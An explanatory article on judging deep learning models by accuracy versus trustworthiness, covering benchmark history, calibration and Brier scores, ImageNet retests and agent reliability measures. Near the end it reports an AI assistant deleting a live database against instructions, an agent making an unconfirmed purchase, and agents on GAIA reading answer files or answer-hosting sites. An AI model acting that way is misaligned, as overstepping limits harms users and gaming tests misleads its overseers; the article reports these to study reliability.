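# Trustworthiness and accuracy as criteria for evaluating deep learning models

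## What accuracy and trustworthiness mean in model evaluation

Machine learning produces computer programs, called models, that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. People use deep learning models to transcribe speech, read medical scans, translate, and write text and software. Researchers compare these models mostly by accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right. Critics object that accuracy leaves out much of what a person relying on the model needs to know, such as whether its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, whether it gives the same answer to the same question twice, and how well it performs when conditions differ from those of the test. Such properties are commonly called trustworthiness. Hardly anyone denies that they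 matter, but researchers disagree about how to measure them and whether they should count in ranking models.

### Test sets, benchmarks and leaderboards

To train a model, developers run examples through it and adjust its internal settings until its outputs match the right answers. A model could reach a perfect match by memorising the examples, and it would then be useless on anything new. So developers split their data. The model learns from the training set, while the test set stays out of training and serves only to check the result. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The accuracy of a model on such a test is

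accuracy = (test items the model gets right) ÷ (all test items)

and the best methods now reach about 99.87% on MNIST, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. That comes to 13 mistakes in 10,000 images.

A benchmark turns a test of this kind into a public contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components: a learning problem (which digit is this?), a dataset with a fixed split into training and test items, a metric, and a leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reprints an early leaderboard that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept on a personal website. In February 1999 its two columns listed each method and its test error, which ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with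 tools such as a web browser or a code editor, the counterpart of accuracy is the success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes.

A test score matters because it estimates how often the model would be right on new items. Freiesleben and Zezulka say this estimate is sound if the test items are independent of the model, they are drawn at random from the same source as the new items, and there are enough of them. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or slightly under one percentage point, so a rival model that gets 910 right may have scored higher by chance. More data helps less with the requirement that the items share a source. A score on scans from one hospital's machines estimates accuracy on further scans from those machines, but accuracy at another hospital remains unknown.

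### How accuracy became the yardstick

Researchers shared test data long before the practice became popular. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits handwritten by 50 people, and Highleyman later mailed copies on punch cards to researchers who asked. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* estimates that he may have sent fewer than twenty copies. Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs used 40 of the writers for training and the other 10 for testing, perhaps the first split of its kind, and got about 60% of the characters wrong.

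The method became the norm because a funder needed it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, had paid for AI since the 1950s with few conditions. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe programme managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to assess the work and went partly by the nervousness and perspiration of the researchers presenting it. Then the field's grand promises failed and money ran short. In 1985 the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition: whoever transcribed the most words correctly from a recording that no contestant had used before would get the grant, and all entrants had to share their methods. (*Patterns, predictions, and actions* credits the idea to Charles Wayne, the manager who put it into practice.)

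The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A statistical model from the firm BBN Technologies, of a type that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won clearly. People knew that word accuracy was a crude measure, since omitting "not" from a transcript lowered the score no more than omitting "the". But it settled the years-long argument over which approach worked better.

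The habit spread from speech to language processing and computer vision. Early machine learning papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and show which method needs less data. Koch and Peterson recount that tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these curves. A state-of-the-art score, the best result yet on a benchmark, became necessary but not sufficient for acceptance at the major publication venues.

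The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, asked models to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, beat the other entries by about 11 percentage points, and deep learning later took over the field. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. These rates depend on the contest's choice to count a prediction as right if the correct label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule can reward the less sensible set of guesses. For a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while a model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects one might see in a street gets none.

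Statisticians long warned that a test set loses its independence once people tune models against it, and advised keeping it locked away. Machine learning researchers instead published their test sets online. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they should not have. Benchmarking has continued since the image contests. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that new benchmarks for language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now appear and are beaten "with clockwork regularity".

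### What papers praise and what they measure

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions line by line and marked each sentence that presented a property as desirable. Performance was the most common, appearing in 96% of the papers, followed by generalization (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%) and efficiency (84%). No paper mentioned autonomy or justice, and only two mentioned possible harm. The papers consistently used performance to mean correctness averaged over individual predictions, with each weighted equally.

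Birhane and colleagues found that generalization usually meant good performance on several datasets, with little argument that the results would hold beyond them, so the figure for generalization does not necessarily show concern for how models behave outside the test. They deliberately sampled famous papers, and authors write introductions to win over reviewers, so the percentages are better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what individual researchers cared about. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained, though they agreed well on the order of the values across the whole set.

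*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sampled 200 papers from language and vision conferences between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. Accuracy or its complement, the error rate, was the most common kind of metric, but it appeared in only 76 papers. F-scores and overlap measures, which combine false alarms and misses into one number, appeared in 74. Nearly all the papers (175) tested models on data from the same source as the training data, while 53 used data from elsewhere, and some used both. Only 31 reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and 26 gave any error bars. None of the study's nine categories of metric covers calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. The nearest is likelihood, which depends on the probability that a model assigns to the test data.

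So accuracy in the strict sense was less dominant than its critics sometimes imply. But most of the popular metrics treated different kinds of error alike. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, the error counts the same whether the pedestrian is on the pavement or crossing the road. Hutchinson and colleagues set out six assumptions behind treating accuracy as a proxy for fitness for use, including that all failures are equivalent and that the test data resemble the data the model will receive once deployed.

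Both samples predate ChatGPT and today's language models, so they are best read as evidence of past practice. The evidence about current practice is mostly testimony. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be the primary unit of scientific value in machine learning, criticizes the field for still often judging work by benchmark numbers. This is an argued opinion, which is weaker evidence than a count.

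### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, a willingness to act on its output. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the model that would justify relying on it, so people can trust a bad model or distrust a good one. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) imagine ten AI doctors that diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy and radiotherapy. They suppose that most patients would want to see the cancer on the scan first. A mark on the scan would probably raise the patient's trust. Whether it also gives the patient a better reason for trust depends on whether the mark shows a tumour and whether the marked area influenced the models' diagnosis.

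The scope of trustworthiness is unsettled. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI named seven principles: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) searched the literature for ways to score systems on all seven and based their findings on 63 publications. They found a range of established metrics for fairness but could offer little more than starting points for the other six principles, and they saw serious barriers to a common standard. Reliability is narrower, the part of trustworthiness suited to measurement. It covers consistency, robustness, predictability and limited harm when the model fails.

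Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. The confidence may be a probability the network computes with its answer or, for a language model, a number it writes when asked. Abstention means declining to answer or answering "I don't know". To abstain usefully, a model needs some signal of doubt, because abstaining at random discards right answers along with wrong ones. Plain accuracy and most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

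Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change. The change may be an accident, such as motion blur in a photograph, or an attack, in which someone alters the input to cause an error. Mucsányi and colleagues trace much of the loss of performance under such changes to spurious cues. If the cars in training photographs nearly always stand on a highway, a network can learn to identify cars by the highway. Its accuracy stays high on test photographs from the same collection but can drop steeply on photographs of cars in a field.

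Consistency is the degree to which a model gets the same result when it repeats a task. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs can end differently. An agent with an 80% success rate might complete the same eight tasks out of ten every time, or it might complete each of the ten on four attempts out of five. In the first case, a user can learn which two tasks not to give the agent, but in the second, the user has to check every result.

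### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 cases and each gets 900 right, so both have an accuracy of 90%. The first assigns 99% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 95% confidence to 800 of its answers, of which 760 are right, and 70% to the other 200, of which 140 are right.

Expected calibration error puts a number on the gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

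expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

All of the first classifier's answers fall into one group, so its expected calibration error is |0.90 − 0.99| = 0.09. The second classifier gets 760 out of 800 answers right (95%) in one group and 140 out of 200 (70%) in the other. Its accuracy equals its confidence in both groups, so its expected calibration error is zero.

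This difference matters to a user who has time to check only 200 answers by hand. The user would check the second classifier's 70% group, which leaves 40 errors among the other 800 answers. With the first classifier, the user has to pick answers at random, and about 80 errors remain.

Expected calibration error has a loophole, though. If the first classifier attached 90% to everything, its error would also drop to zero, while its confidence would still give the user no hint about which answers to doubt. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, picks up the difference. Let *p* be the stated confidence in an answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, which looks only at the answer the model chose,

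Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

and lower is better. The first classifier scores 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.098, nearly all of it from the 100 wrong answers given at 99% confidence. For the second, the 95% group averages 0.0475 and the 70% group 0.21, which makes 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.080. A classifier that attached 90% to everything would land between them at 0.090.

The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the model reports its true probability of being right. Call that true probability *q*. The expected penalty for reporting *p* is

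*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the score.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. One is the average of |*p* − *y*|, the distance without the square. Its expected value, *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, is linear in *p* and, when *q* is above one half, is lowest at *p* = 1. A model therefore scores best by reporting certainty in every answer that is more likely right than wrong, which puts the overconfident classifier ahead.

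| Measure (lower is better, except accuracy) | Always 99% | 95% or 70% | Always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Average distance (not proper) | 0.108 | 0.160 | 0.180 |

All of these figures come from one run on one test set. Measuring robustness and consistency requires further experiments, with altered inputs and repeated runs, and there is no agreed way to weigh their results against a Brier score.

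### Five views on what to do

Some researchers would keep ranking models by accuracy, on the grounds that such rankings have been informative and tend to hold across datasets. Others would report calibration, robustness and consistency alongside accuracy. Some want to change the main score so that it penalises a wrong answer more than an abstention. A more ambitious proposal is to combine the separate properties into a single trust score and rank models by that. The most sceptical view is that test scores cannot establish trustworthiness at all, because of doubts about construct validity (whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure). Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) raised such doubts about benchmarks of "general" ability in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*.

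## The case for ranking models by accuracy

Researchers who disagree on other questions can still agree on which model got more test items right. This let rule-based and statistical systems compete in DARPA's speech contests without their developers having to agree on theory. Supporters of accuracy also argue that models tend to keep their ranking on new data, even though their accuracy scores change.

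### The common task method

The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method. In its strict form, anyone can obtain the training data, all competitors attempt the same task, and a referee automatically scores each entry on test data hidden from them. Most public benchmarks relax the last condition, since researchers usually have the test data on their own computers.

*Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how the method helped DARPA's speech programme. The programme paid for TIMIT, a shared collection of recordings in which 630 speakers each read ten sentences. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist quoted in the chapter, called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and wrote that funders could measure progress over time. Researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

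A shared score can also draw attention to a neglected method. From 2006 to 2009 the film company Netflix ran a $1 million contest to predict its subscribers' film ratings, and 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 entries. Netflix scored entries by the size of their prediction errors, since ratings are not simply right or wrong. The contest made matrix factorization well known. This method describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations as early as 1998, but only the contest made clear that it beat the older method of looking for viewers with similar tastes. A shared dataset also counters the suspicion that a researcher picked test data to suit the method.

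The statistician David Donoho attributes some of the rapid recent progress in AI to what he calls "frictionless reproducibility". *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) summarises this as shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. These make it easy to compare models. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, is small enough for a modest laboratory to use. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that more than 15,000 papers report CIFAR-10 results.

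This record suggests that benchmarks helped, but computing power and datasets also grew enormously over the same decades, so we cannot tell from it how much of the progress came from benchmarks. Hardt calls their success "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". Experiments that test whether the rankings are reliable provide better evidence.

### The ImageNet retest

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to select those that showed the right object, with instructions modeled on the original ones. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team took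 the place of the students who had labeled the original images. The team then tested a decade's worth of published models on the new sets.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed:

| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
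|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The top-ranked model did change, but the top models had scored within half a point of each other on the original test. With 10,000 images, the margin of error is up to one point either way.

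A straight line predicts the new ImageNet score well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that scored 75% on the old test would get about 63% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would get about 68.6%, so the five-point lead grows to 5.5 points. On CIFAR-10, where the slope is 1.69, the same lead grows to about 8.5 points.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new tests were harder because of small differences in how people chose the images. To test this, they assembled three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. All the images had correct labels, but the sets differed in how often workers had picked an image as an example of its class. When workers had picked the images 93% of the time on average, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 73% they scored 11.8 points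 lower. This spread of about 14 points is as large as the range among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. The experiment doesn't fully explain why the new tests were harder, because workers picked the original images 71% of the time, close to the rate for the set with the biggest drop. But it makes a statement like "image classifiers are 80% accurate" hard to interpret without knowing how people chose the test images.

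Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores could fall while the order holds. Give each image a difficulty *t* and each classifier a skill *s*, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*, then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *m*) ÷ √(*v* + 1))

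On any test set, the classifier with more skill has the higher accuracy. If *v* = 1.25, the square root is 1.5, and two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.05 score 84% and 76% on a test with mean difficulty 0. On a harder test with mean difficulty 0.6, they score 73% and 62%. Both scores fall, the order stays the same and the gap widens, much as in the retest. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation. It depends on the assumption that a single number captures each classifier's skill. If one classifier were better at animals and another at vehicles, the order could depend on the mix of images.

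### Why a reused test set still works

By 2019, researchers had tuned models against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost ten years, and statisticians had good reason to expect inflated scores. For example, a contestant could submit 2,500 sets of random guesses to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no items, and each set would score close to 50%. The contestant could then keep the sets that scored above 50%, reverse every guess in the sets that scored below it, and take a majority vote on each item. The result would score about 65% on this test and 50% on any other, because the contestant used the scores to infer this test's answers without learning anything about the task.

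If something similar had happened with ImageNet, part of the newer models' lead would depend on the particular test images, and the lead would shrink on new ones. The slopes of 1.11 and 1.69 show that the lead grew instead. Recht and colleagues therefore rule out the most harmful kind of overfitting for these two benchmarks. They cannot rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not change the ranking.

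They suggest two reasons why reuse did so little harm. The first is that researchers may unintentionally follow a rule similar to the Ladder, an algorithm Avrim Blum and Hardt designed for competitions. The Ladder gives contestants a new score only when an entry clearly beats their previous best, so they learn little from failed attempts. Researchers, likewise, mostly build on methods that have set a new record. The second reason is that researchers try a narrow range of models. They train neural networks by similar methods on the same training images, and none of these networks resembles a majority vote over random guesses. The CIFAR-10 networks shared many of their errors, which supports the second explanation, but Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for favouring either one.

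### ImageNot

The retest stayed as close to ImageNet as possible. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether the ranking would hold on a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it. They matched only the scale, 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. They chose classes that do not appear in ImageNet and skipped the human label checks that ImageNet relied on. A program picked images from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, so many labels are wrong.

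Salaudeen and Hardt then trained six well-known architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on this data. Someone who knows the expected ranking could unintentionally keep adjusting a disappointing model until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they chose in advance the few settings they could tune and gave each model the same number of training runs.

The best model reached about 50% on ImageNot, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six architectures ranked in the same order on both. Their relative improvements over AlexNet were also similar. A straight line relating the two sets of scores has a slope of 0.46 and accounts for about 98% of the variation. The order also held for average accuracy over 17 kinds of altered test images, such as blurred and rotated ones.

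Wrong labels lower models' scores but don't necessarily change their ranking. Suppose a test has 1,000 classes and a share *r* of its labels is random. A model with true accuracy *a* will score about (1 − *r*) × *a*, because it will rarely match a random label by chance. With *r* at 0.4, models with true accuracies of 85% and 75% would score 51% and 45%. In a similar theoretical result, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect just one label per item. This makes benchmarks even cheaper for anyone who only wants a ranking.

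Six architectures can be ranked in 720 different orders, so chance is a poor explanation for the matching order. But these six span a decade of large improvements, which makes their order easier to reproduce than that of this year's top five. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose architectures that had become popular through their success on ImageNet, and limited tuning may have left some of them below their best performance.

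Other work on images has found limits to this stability. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels for the ImageNet test images. Among the weaker half of the models, accuracy under the old labels predicted accuracy under the new ones well. The relationship weakened among the stronger models, some of which had become more accurate than the original labels. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models that link images and text, found that ImageNet rank did not reflect changes in the models' order from one dataset to the next. Earlier, on LeCun's 1999 leaderboard, the best support vector machine, a rival method, came within 0.1 percentage points of the best neural network. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give such close results as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. Neural networks were clearly superior only on larger benchmarks such as ImageNet.

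### The argument against more measures

A defender of accuracy can use these findings to argue against adding measures of trustworthiness. Accuracy rankings have held up under a retest and a change of dataset, and a new measure would have to be shown to be similarly reliable. Many of the proposed measures are also vague. People can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a frog, but there is no comparable test for whether a system is transparent. McCormack and Bendechache found established metrics for only one of the seven principles they examined.

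With many candidate measures, developers can choose the ones that favour their model. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of five unrelated measures favours one or the other by chance. Each developer has a 31 in 32 chance of finding at least one measure on which their model wins. Even for a single property, the choice of formula can determine which model wins. In the earlier comparison of three classifiers, the one that always gave 99% confidence had the worst Brier score but the best average distance, so its developer would want to publish the average distance.

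A measure of trustworthiness may also fail to predict what a user cares about. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand deliberate attacks. It did about as well on the new test images as its ordinary accuracy predicted, so the training brought no visible benefit there. This result covers only one model and one kind of robustness.

The objection about choice is sound, but it supports a fixed rule more than it supports accuracy. The ImageNet challenge's five-guess rule was also a choice. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that model rankings are largely the same whether one allows five guesses, allows one, or accepts several correct labels, although finer comparisons depend on the choice. Contestants could not pick the most flattering version because everyone had agreed on one in advance. A benchmark could fix the Brier score in the same way. The formulas for calibration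 are also as exact as the one for accuracy.

Hardt argues that benchmarks have been good at ranking models, but does not conclude that accuracy is enough. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt lists the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and depend on poorly rewarded annotators, and then writes, "All of this is true." In October 2026, Quanta Magazine reported Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

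### Better is not always good enough

A ranking can be stable even when every model in it is unfit for use. If three systems for reading scans find 50%, 60% and 70% of tumours, and their order is the same at every hospital, a hospital knows which to prefer but may still be right to reject all three. To decide, it needs to know what share of tumours each system finds in its own patients, and accuracy figures did not carry over in the experiments above.

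In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that a benchmark can work as a compass, showing developers whether they are heading in the right direction, without being a certificate that a system is ready. A developer misled by a compass wastes a training run, whereas a bad certificate that lets a faulty system through usually harms users who had no part in the testing. Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025), in which practitioners in all settings used benchmarks to compare models. Those in academia considered them suitable for tracking research progress, while those in product and policy work often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

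Today's best language models can have high accuracy scores without being consistently correct. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in groups of four related questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every question in a group correctly every time, these five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

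### From image classifiers to language models

The models compared in the ImageNet experiments trained on the same images. Language models train on text that differs between developers, and outsiders seldom know what it contains. Some models have therefore trained more than others on the kind of question on a test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. Koyejo cites Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who found that such differences distort comparisons between model families even when nobody has cheated.

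In the skill model, practice on similar questions can change which classifier ranks first. The two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.05 scored 84% and 76%. If practice adds 0.6 to the weaker one's effective skill on this test alone, it will score 86% and take the lead. It would fall behind again on a test for which neither had prepared. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task just before the test, but companies that keep their models private do not always allow others to train them.

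The reassuring result about test-set reuse also applies less widely than it once did. ImageNet researchers learned about the test images through scores and, by convention, kept the images out of training. But test questions for language models can end up in the training text. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends treating test data as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. It favours competitions in which independent teams make their attempts within a limited period.

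Several other conditions have changed. Koyejo cites two 2026 studies. Akhtar and colleagues found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models, and Wang and colleagues found that errors in the tasks changed the rankings of AI agents. Language benchmarks often average over many tasks, and Hardt notes that adding a weak model to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models. Benchmarks can be made harder as models improve, but Hardt's group proved that progress on benchmarks of this kind can stall after a few rounds.

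So the image results are good evidence for comparing models that share their training data, but much weaker evidence for a leaderboard that ranks finished products from competing companies. Such a leaderboard can lose its value quickly. For example, OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls this the most visible case of a wider problem with leaked test data and wrong reference answers. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would let readers check whether the ranking holds.

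## The case for reporting reliability beside accuracy

Many researchers would keep the accuracy figure and publish other measures beside it, so that someone choosing a model can see how it fails as well as how often. An early large attempt was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which researchers at Stanford University released in 2022. They tested dozens of language models on seven measures, as Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan recall in *New Paper*, a blog post about their own later research: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity (abusive language in the output) and efficiency. The Stanford team wanted to keep the six measures other than accuracy from becoming an afterthought, and to show where a model did well on one measure but badly on another.

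HELM dealt with models that answer in text. An agent that changes bookings or edits a database can do damage that a wrong test answer cannot, and its user may need it to handle the same request the same way each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds a profile for agents, starting from failures in actual use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

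### The argument from aviation and nuclear power

Engineers certify aircraft and reactors on their risk of failure rather than their average performance. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically and set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate how likely each is. Carmakers test what a vehicle does when a sensor breaks or the weather turns bad.

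Rabanser and colleagues surveyed the standards in these and other industries and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability is whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the system breaks its operating rules and how much harm follows. Industries with different machines and regulators arrived at these concerns separately, so the concerns probably don't depend on the type of machine and should apply to agents too.

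That is a good reason to ask the four questions of an agent, but it lends less support to any particular number. In engineering, reliability means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The aviation target makes sense because engineers agree on what a catastrophic failure is and know roughly what a flight involves. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that neither point is settled for agents, which may meet any web page or instruction and may reach the right result by an unsafe route. They present their measures as a working substitute until the field has proper definitions.

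Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average benchmark accuracy does not measure reliability. In their view, a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and documents the evidence, and that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. They would count a correct answer based on unsound reasoning as a failure, and a justified request for human review as a success. By this standard, evaluators would have to redo a model's reliability profile for each product that uses the model.

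### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues turned the four concerns into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The most important one for consistency is outcome consistency. Run each task several times and let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

The formula is derived from the variance of the results, which is *p*(1 − *p*) when a run can only succeed or fail and *p* is the proportion that succeed. The variance peaks at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by this peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly.

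Three more measures of consistency concern how the agent worked. The first compares the mix of actions between runs, such as the share of web searches and file edits. The second compares the order of the actions by counting how many one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other. The third measures how much time and money the runs use and how widely these amounts vary.

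The three measures of robustness are ratios with the same form:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions (at most 1)

The changed conditions are faults in the agent's tools, new data formats, and rewordings of the instructions.

For predictability, the profile includes expected calibration error and the Brier score, each subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. It adds discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent whose confidence had nothing to do with its results would score about 0.5. The remaining two measures, compliance and harm severity, combine into

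safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a rule violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where a violation of low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. The study also reports an overall reliability score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of it because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

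Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 60% and fails the rest, so its chance of success on each task, *p*, is either 1 or 0, and its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent has a *p* of 0.6 on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.2², or 0.04.

Repeated-success measures show the same contrast in terms closer to what a user needs. For *k* attempts at each task, researchers use

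pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent | Agent that always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0 |
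| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |

Which agent is better depends on the use. A programmer who can run an agent five times and automatically check whether the code works should prefer the erratic one. An airline that uses an agent to decide on refunds should prefer the steady one, because it needs to give customers in the same circumstances the same answer.

The 0.04 figure assumes that we know the erratic agent's true chance of success. With five runs per task, some tasks will have the same result in every run by luck, so the expected score is 0.04 + 4 × 0.24 ÷ 5, or about 0.23. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results site, explains that the score should describe the runs the team observed, not an unlimited number of hypothetical ones. A draft of the study used a formula that overstated the variance, so any task without a unanimous result scored zero, and the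 erratic agent would have averaged 0.09. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The range of 30% to 75% in the blog post on the draft therefore cannot be compared with the corrected range of 0.55 to 0.87 across 15 agents.

### The experiment

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It ran each one as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and changes a database of bookings.

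An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* entry for τ-bench, some official solutions cancelled flights against the airline's policy, and some tasks referred to dates that had already passed. On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working folder, and many went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team blocked access to both for the final version.

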